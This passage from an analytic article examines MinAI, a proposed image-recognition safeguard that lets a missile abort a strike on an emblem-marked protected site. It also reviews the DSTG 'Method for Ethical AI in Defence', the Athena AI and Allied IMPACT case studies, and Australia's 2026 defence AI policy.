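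They suggest that the ability to recognise protected objects could become a recommended standard. They cite the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as a precedent, because its parties agreed to consider "a precise proposition" when science later improved weapons. Countries would share the code and the training images. Sharing them would make MinAI affordable for poorer countries, put moral pressure on companies that left it out, and expose weaknesses so that engineers could fix them.

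However, Article 36 requires states to determine whether the law prohibits a weapon, not whether a safer version is available, so a missile without MinAI could still pass. Nardacci (2026) argues in a self-published paper, *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, that systematically leaving out feasible safeguards for recognising surrender may deserve scrutiny under existing humanitarian law. If states accepted that argument, the recommended standard would carry more weight.

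Sharing training data also creates a security problem, because anyone could tamper with it. Devitt and colleagues propose protecting the data, forbidding developers to start from networks trained on unverified sources, and requiring suppliers to hand over everything needed to rebuild the system.

### Could an enemy defeat it?

Galliott and Scholz raise three countermeasures themselves. The most obvious is to paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Using the emblem to shield fighters can be perfidy, a violation of the laws of war, but some fighters will do it anyway. Galliott and Scholz reply that planners can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that such a distinctive symbol is easy to look for from the air. Once planners know that a cross is false, it is no longer unexpected, and the weapon will ignore it.

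That works for an old fake, but not for one painted an hour before the strike. Devitt and colleagues add that software should detect when the cross is on a tank or the vehicle has no official beacon. This would catch more fakes but require more interpretation, which MinAI was meant to avoid.

The rule about unexpected objects has another weakness, which the 2018 article does not discuss. If planners mistake a hospital for an enemy headquarters, they can mark its emblem as expected, and the safeguard will not stop the strike. "Expected" should mean that a named person has examined that emblem and approved the strike despite it. An emblem should never count as expected just because the hospital is on a list of known hospitals.

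An enemy could also damage the sensor. Galliott and Scholz answer that people who shoot at an incoming weapon in self-defence are not behaving like a humanitarian object, so MinAI isn't needed. They add that blinding the weapon to cause a humanitarian disaster is a crime, and that it could only work if the planners had already aimed at a protected site. The first answer is inadequate because gunfire from the warehouse roof isn't evidence about the medical tents in the yard. Engineers could make the weapon abort whenever its sensor fails, but then an enemy could stop any strike by blinding it. This criticism also comes from examining the design, not from a published critic.

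The third countermeasure is to alter an object's appearance so that a neural network misreads it. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which markings that looked like ordinary wear made a network misread stop signs every time. A second team tested markings on a detector, which must locate an object in a scene before naming it, and got no errors. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine a trick that works at every angle and distance, though they call for more research. But the second team's markings were designed to fool a different kind of network, and a real opponent would design them for the detector in use. Publishing the code would help that opponent as well as the defenders.

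### Missed civilians and false aborts

Most civilians carry no emblem, so a family in the house next to the warehouse would not trigger MinAI. The passenger train in Galliott and Scholz's example wouldn't either, unless someone had added trains to the list. The article doesn't address this gap, which is large because many of the errors that Devitt and colleagues describe involve civilians whom attackers failed to notice or mistook for fighters.

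False aborts are a published concern. Devitt and colleagues set out eight combinations of what the target is, what the operator believes and what the machine perceives. In four of them, the operator recognises protection and there is no strike. MinAI can matter only in the other four:

| Actual target | What the weapon perceives | Without MinAI | With MinAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Protected site hit | Strike aborted correctly |
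| Protected | Not protected | Protected site hit | Protected site hit |
| Not protected | Protected | Military target hit | Strike aborted by mistake |
| Not protected | Not protected | Military target hit | Military target hit |

They expect mistaken aborts to be infrequent, but even a low error rate can produce many of them, because most strikes are not aimed at hospitals. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 approved strikes would hit a marked protected site by mistake. If the software recognises 90% of those sites and gives a false alarm on 1% of the other targets, it correctly stops 18 strikes and wrongly stops about 100. Those mistaken aborts may well be acceptable, since a force can often repeat a lawful strike but cannot undo an attack on a hospital. But commanders whose troops are under fire might switch the system off. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other,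 as Scholz did with digits, but the error rates also depend on the conditions of use. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* likewise warns against treating reliability as a simple measure.

The safeguard could also make people less careful. Devitt and colleagues call MinAI a safety net that doesn't detract from anything a human would do, which assumes that people behave the same way with it as without it. Galliott and Scholz's handbook chapter lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the possible consequences. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly traces the real risks of military AI in general to how people use machines and sometimes rely on them too much.

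The invented numbers can also extend the published objection. MinAI cuts mistaken strikes on marked sites from 20 to 2, so operators would have to become ten times as careless about those sites to cancel the benefit. But suppose there are also 200 mistaken strikes on unmarked civilians, which MinAI never catches. If operators become only 10% more careless about unmarked civilians, they add 20 mistaken strikes, more than the 18 that MinAI prevented. A fair trial would therefore have to measure how people approve strikes with and without MinAI, as well as how well the software recognises emblems.

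The handbook chapter lists another possible consequence, that someone may deny combatants the technology they need to surrender. If weapons come to rely on surrender beacons, an officer could keep soldiers fighting by refusing to give them beacons.

### The dispute over a ban

The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she rejects the view that states may reinterpret legal norms that stand in the way of new weapons. She argues that security depends first on respect for legal principles that derive from moral ones and cannot be reinterpreted in this way. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) goes further and opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules better than people do. Better compliance, the main benefit Arkin hoped for, would not answer either argument.

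Both works are about autonomous weapons in general, and their arguments do not easily apply to a missile that can only refuse a human order. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues more broadly that criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Galliott and Scholz, on the other side of the debate, also failed to separate these types when they treated the campaign against killer robots as a campaign against all AI in weapons, since a ban on machines that choose whom to kill could leave MinAI legal.

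Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, criticises the idea of ethical weapons in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). She argues that defenders of these weapons treat responsibility for killing as a technical problem and overlook the people killed. In her view, a machine cannot share moral responsibility because such responsibility depends on relations between people who are vulnerable to one another. She criticises Arkin and a separate proposal by Galliott to spread responsibility among programmers, manufacturers, officers and, to some extent, machines. She replies that accepting blame for a badly built algorithm is not equivalent to accepting blame for a death.

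Schwarz criticizes only systems that use AI to identify targets and decide to kill, and she does not discuss MinAI. Her complaint about forgotten victims hardly applies to MinAI, which is meant to protect them, but her worry about responsibility does. After a strike on a hospital, an officer could say that the missile raised no alarm, and the manufacturer could say that the officer chose the target. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz also argue that autonomous weapons make killing more routine and so erode moral restraint. A trusted abort function might have a milder effect of this kind, though they are writing about much more autonomous machines.

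On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva extended its discussions on lethal autonomous weapons by two years, with the aim of "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The countries did not commit to the binding rules that UN secretary-general António Guterres had sought. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

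Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, but they did not succeed. The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement".

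How any future accord treats MinAI will depend largely on how it defines an autonomous weapon. The US Defense Department's definition, which Bächle and Bareis quote, covers weapons that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A missile whose only autonomous function is to abort a strike doesn't fit that definition, so rules based on it could restrict weapons that select their own targets while still allowing, or even requiring, weapons that can only abort strikes.

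## What does the DSTG ethical AI method require, and how has it been used?

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to find the ethical problems in each AI project while there is still time to fix them. An abort function deals with only one kind of mistake in one kind of machine, and a defence department also buys AI that sorts intelligence, predicts repairs and helps decide promotions. The other two authors are Scholz and Robert Bolia of DSTG. Kate Devitt and Michael Gan, an air force wing commander, led the planning of the workshop that the report came from, so Scholz contributed less to it than to MinAI or the training loss.

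According to its disclaimer, the report presents the outcomes of a workshop and is not an official position of Defence. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) released it that February and called its suggestions a "starting point".

### From 84 hypotheses to five facets

The workshop ran in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019 and drew 104 people from 45 organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, BAE Systems and several universities. Participants sat at eight tables, each assigned a use of AI such as applying force or managing personnel. They posted hypotheses on an online platform called BetterBeliefs. Each hypothesis was a short claim, usually about what people should or should not do, that a reasonable person could accept or reject. Other users voted on it, attached evidence for or against it, and rated the quality of each other's evidence, which ranged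 from Wikipedia articles to peer-reviewed papers.

Only 56 of the 104 people used the platform. They added 84 hypotheses and 227 pieces of evidence, rated evidence 637 times and cast 964 votes. Each hypothesis had two scores. "Degree of belief" was the share of voters who agreed with it. "Weight of evidence" rose with good supporting evidence, fell with good refuting evidence, and had no upper limit. The organisers kept a hypothesis if it had a weight above 7, a belief above 0.8, more than two pieces of evidence and more than 11 contributors.

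These thresholds favour claims that few people dispute. If 12 people vote and two disagree, belief is 0.83 and the hypothesis can survive, but a third dissenter lowers it to 0.75 and eliminates the hypothesis. Refuting evidence also pulls the weight of a contested claim towards zero. So a claim such as "no machine should ever select a human target" could fail because it attracts excellent evidence on both sides, while "AI systems should be safe" would pass easily. That may be fine for collecting engineering advice, but people often disagree about the hardest ethical questions.

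Devitt and colleagues acknowledge that the data was patchy. The average hypothesis attracted about 11 votes and fewer than three pieces of evidence, which is close to the thresholds, so some may have failed only because too few people responded to them. The organisers had also posted hypotheses of their own before the workshop, which gave those hypotheses longer to collect votes. Some were adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of principles from the engineering body IEEE. The organisers later used the same principles to help consolidate their framework, so any agreement between the framework and the principles is weak confirmation.

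The final topics came from the hypotheses that survived the voting, existing ethical frameworks, and further consultation with DSTG, the armed forces and TAS. The selection was therefore less mechanical than the numerical thresholds make it look.

The report also declares a conflict of interest in an appendix. Devitt had helped design BetterBeliefs at Queensland University of Technology, which owns the intellectual property, and she was chief executive of the company licensed to use it. The workshop used the platform on a free trial, with approval from a DSTG official. This addresses the commercial conflict reasonably well, but it would have been better if someone with no stake in the platform had checked the scoring.

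### What the facets ask

Participants noticed that published AI principles often conflict, so the report offers areas of inquiry, or "facets", instead of another set of principles. Each facet has a main question, and together they cover 20 topics.

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command, education |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Human factors, transparency, confidence, resilience, scope, integration, effectiveness |
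| Trust | Why should anyone trust it? | Safety, testing and evaluation, supply chain, sovereign (Australian) capability, data subjects, authority pathway, misuse and risks |
| Law | How can people use it within the law? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | How do people record what it does? | Accountability, explainability |

Under responsibility, the report warns of "moral crumple zones", where operators take the blame for the failure of a larger system they barely controlled. Under governance, it raises the question of how a commander should interpret a machine's confidence score of 65%. The figure might describe accuracy or reliability, and a classifier can also give a high score to a kind of object that was not in its training data.

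The "authority pathway" topic covers software that helps people make lawful decisions at the moment of attack. The example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew mistook it for a fighter. The ship's computer readouts showed a civilian transponder signal, and another ship confirmed that the aircraft was climbing, not diving. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could have shown the captain this conflicting evidence, but add that there may not have been time to consider several explanations. Traceability means being able to "rewind" a decision like this afterwards.

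Law is the facet with no equivalent in the other frameworks the report compares, and Scholz's influence is easiest to see there. The report cites his article with Galliott and asserts that MinAI could be used today in all existing types of conventional weapon, a claim that goes well beyond any published test of the idea. Under de-escalation, the report considers whether losing a drone instead of a crewed aircraft makes retaliation less likely. In June 2019, President Trump called off a strike on Iran after hearing that it might kill 150 people, and said this was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone.

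Two topics are very few for a facet that has to cover all of humanitarian law. The report mentions proportionality and the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, but neither has its own topic. This looks like a side effect of building the list from what participants posted and voted for.

### The checklist, the matrix and the LEAPP

The workshop organisers wrote three tools for putting the facets to use. The checklist asks a project team to:

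1. Describe the military context in which the AI will work.
2. Explain the types of decisions it will support.
3. Explain how it will work with human operators so that decisions are effective and ethical, and how the team will guard against misuse.
4. Explain which ethical frameworks the team will use.
5. Employ experts in fields such as military ethics, law and human factors.
6. Use suitable verification and validation techniques to reduce risk.

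The second tool, the Ethical AI Risk Matrix, is a table with eight columns and a row for each activity. The version below shows those columns as rows. Its middle column paraphrases the report's sample row, and its right column covers an imagined project to build software that helps the missile in the earlier warehouse example recognise red crosses.

| Column | The report's sample | Imagined project |
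|---|---|---|
| Activity | AI project activity | Test the emblem detector in poor visibility |
| Ethical issue | Unjust bias in the algorithm | Law: protected symbols and surrender |
| Risk | High | High: the missile could hit a medical tent hidden by smoke |
| Actions | Evaluate and reduce bias | Film marked tents in smoke, in dust and at night, then count missed emblems and false alarms |
| Timeline | First two quarters | April to June |
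| Outcome | Less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders | No more than 5% of emblems missed in any condition, with results sent to the weapons reviewers |
| Assignee | Stakeholder #1 | Head of testing |
| Status | 50% complete | 30% complete, night filming not started |

The matrix is simple and probably useful, mainly because it puts a name and a date beside each problem. But according to the instructions, the risk column is for the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody addresses the issue, and the sample outcome is about stakeholder support. Someone following the instructions literally could give a low rating to a danger to civilians that threatened neither the budget nor the schedule. The imagined row departs from the instructions by recording the harm to people. It also sets a pass mark, which the form does not require.

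The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, or LEAPP, is for larger projects with ethical risk above "a certain threshold", which the report does not set. A contractor would have to describe how it will answer the five facet questions, name its legal and ethical experts, and identify the design milestones at which it will run tests. It would also have to explain how it will supervise subcontractors and work out what training operators need. Defence could then use the plan in its own risk assessment and in the Article 36 review.

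The LEAPP is the only one of the three tools with much potential to force a company to act, because it could become part of a contract. But the published version is a draft that Defence had not approved for official use. Its applicable documents include an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with "XXXX" in place of a reference number. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) confirms that Australia had not adopted an ethics framework specifically for military AI.

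### Athena AI

The best-documented use of the method in a product is Athena AI, made by a small Australian company of the same name. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), including Scholz, describe it in a case study also titled *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. The software looks for civilians, wounded people, protected symbols and signs of surrender, and alerts an operator that a person or object must not be attacked. The company's project with TAS drew on Galliott and Scholz's argument for MinAI, but Athena AI only advises the operator, who still has to act on the warning.

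A former military legal officer began by writing scenarios in which someone has to make a hard decision based on limited intelligence. These scenarios shaped the first user interface and the rules in the software behind it. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists then held workshops with the engineers, which produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The team reviews the framework every six months, considering changes in the law, the performance of the neural networks and advice from weapons review experts.

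The team examined its data using the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of prompts from the Open Data Institute about problems such as biased data and mislabelled objects. It entered the resulting risks into an ethical risk matrix, which it checks at every project milestone.

Roberson and colleagues call this approach "ethics-by-design", meaning that ethical requirements are built into a system from the start rather than used only to test the finished product. Article 36 reviews usually come late in a purchase, when little can be redesigned, so TAS brought lawyers and engineers together early. For example, if a scenario has a wounded fighter lying beside a rifle, the lawyers explain when the law protects him, the engineers add images of injured people to the training data, and the designers decide how the warning should look. A person named in the matrix checks how often the software misses such cases.

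As a result of the process, the team can trace each neural network back to its training data, and operators can see the software's confidence levels and the probability of blast damage. To reduce ethical risks, the team also changed how it trained the AI. However, the case study doesn't identify any feature the team dropped because of an ethical objection, or any serious problem found using the matrix. "Improved ethical decision making" was an official performance measure for the project, but the article doesn't include a measurement of it or any error rates.

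It is also hard to treat Athena AI as a test of the method, because the project started in 2018 and some of its practices went into the 2020 report, so the company helped to create the method it later followed. The assessors were not independent either. They included Stephen Bornstein of Athena AI, four people from TAS, and Rain Liivoja, a law professor who helped lead TAS's work on ethics and law. They report that a DSTG team was independently evaluating how people perform with the software. That evaluation would be much better evidence, although DSTG also published the method.

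### A command system that existed only in part

In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) call their work the first formal application of the method. They applied it to an imagined future system that would let one person command many uncrewed vehicles. They modelled this system on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States and demonstrated at the Autonomous Warrior exercise in 2018. They report that one operator managed 17 vehicles at the exercise, while Scholz told Laird the number was 13.

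The operator calls a "play" (a term from American football), such as "search an area", and the software proposes vehicles and a plan. Before any weapon release, the operator goes through an authority pathway of nine steps based on the law of armed conflict. The imagined version would also monitor the operator's voice and eye movements for signs of overload, and respond by holding back information or taking over tasks.

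Dianna Gaetjens, working under an arrangement between DSTG and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, had about three months and the equivalent of one full-time worker for the study. The team adapted the checklist, examined the system under each of the 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios about the most serious risks. They did not use the matrix or the LEAPP.

The study found that if the software hides a message to help a busy operator concentrate, and the message turns out to be vital, it isn't clear that the operator should take the blame. A short menu of plays could similarly leave an operator responsible for a bad result when the better option was not on the screen. The components came from different countries, which did not fully share how their components worked, so it was extremely difficult to test every interaction. Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence develop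 policies on accountability, training and data, but acknowledged that they had not had time to check thoroughly which policies already existed.

The study records no changes to any machine as a result. The developers of Allied IMPACT never meant to deploy it, so the findings were advice for later designers. This is the earliest form of ethics by design, in which people look for problems before there is a product, and it costs far less than redesigning one. But it can't show whether designers will follow the advice.

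Gaetjens brought an outside perspective, but Devitt had written the method, and she and Christopher Shanahan were among the six experts interviewed for the study. The study is still fairly critical. According to the study, the method is comprehensive and effective but has too many topics for a small team to cover well. It suggests rating each topic from 1 to 3 so that the team can start with the worst risks. It also recommends a glossary, a guidebook for each tool, and three or four questions per topic to connect the facets to the checklist.

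### What outside reviewers thought

In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (2021), written for a research centre at Georgetown University, Zoe Stanley-Lockman called the method "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies" (quoted in Devitt and Copeland). She particularly liked the LEAPP because it would let Defence check that a contractor had dealt with the risks it identified. Contractors would have a reason to cooperate, since a problem found late could delay the project or prevent the sale.

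Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) argue in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* that the method doesn't show how to get from a facet to an ethical requirement, and doesn't specify the wider governance process that would make the results repeatable. They think it lacks the specific guidance that accountable decision-makers need. They make similar criticisms of two sets of American guidance, which leave difficult ethical judgments to staff who may not have the training for them.

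In the command system, for example, transparency is a reason to show the operator more, but human factors may be a reason to show less. The method lists both topics but gives no rule for choosing between them. One team could hide the message and another could display it, and both could complete the checklist correctly.

These reviews are compatible, because Stanley-Lockman praised a procedure for holding contractors to their promises, while Blanchard and colleagues asked how anyone knows the promises are the right ones. Choosing the right promises is the more serious problem, since a contractor can deliver everything in its plan and still have planned for the wrong risks. But no document could settle every such conflict in advance, and a matrix row with a measurable target at least gives a reviewer something specific to object to.

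### Defence policy in 2026

Devitt and Copeland list Athena AI, the command system study, and an Australian trial within a research programme shared with close allies as three early uses of the method. Official policy took longer. InnovationAus' *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* reported that the government's first policy on its own use of AI, in 2024, did not apply to the defence portfolio. By late 2024, Defence had set up a central group for AI governance and begun drafting policies, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Overcoming Challenges for Strategic Advantage*. That article argued for treating battlefield AI separately from office software, because failures in battlefield AI can kill people.

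In March 2026, the Australian Department of Defence published its own policy, *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which covers both kinds of AI. It requires obeying the law, following five principles, and applying controls in proportion to the risk. Under the principles, AI must be accountable, explainable, human-centric, and reliable and secure, and its designers must make it possible to detect and correct unintended bias and harm.

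The policy does not adopt or formally withdraw the DSTG method, and does not mention it even among the related documents at the end. Defence's *Artificial intelligence* web page lists only the policy as a resource. The policy and the method overlap a lot, for example on law, accountability and traceability, but this is poor evidence of influence. The policy traces its principles to the 2024 government policy and a 2019 national ethics framework, and the DSTG report had already compared its own facets with that framework.

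The policy goes further on responsibility. At each stage of a system's life, one identifiable "Accountable Officer" answers for it and must record and accept its risks, limitations and controls. Staff must document each handover to the next officer. For a weapon, they must also seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity", which is close to what TAS had tried to do with Athena AI. But the policy contains no equivalent of the checklist, the matrix or the LEAPP, so each project has to work out how to keep these records. Projects could use the DSTG matrix for part of this, but they don't have to.

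Early reactions have focused on this gap. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* calls the risk-based approach "the right foundation" but questions how the duties of traceability and accountability will work for electronic warfare, where systems must react very quickly. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, says the policy is right but cites criticism that it gives too little detail on implementation. It also raises the question of what standard applies to a soldier who has seconds to approve a target recommended by a coalition partner's AI. The policy says that a human is always accountable, but it does not specify how much that person must know about the recommendation for this to be fair. In 2022, Gaetjens and colleagues wanted Defence to answer this question, among others.
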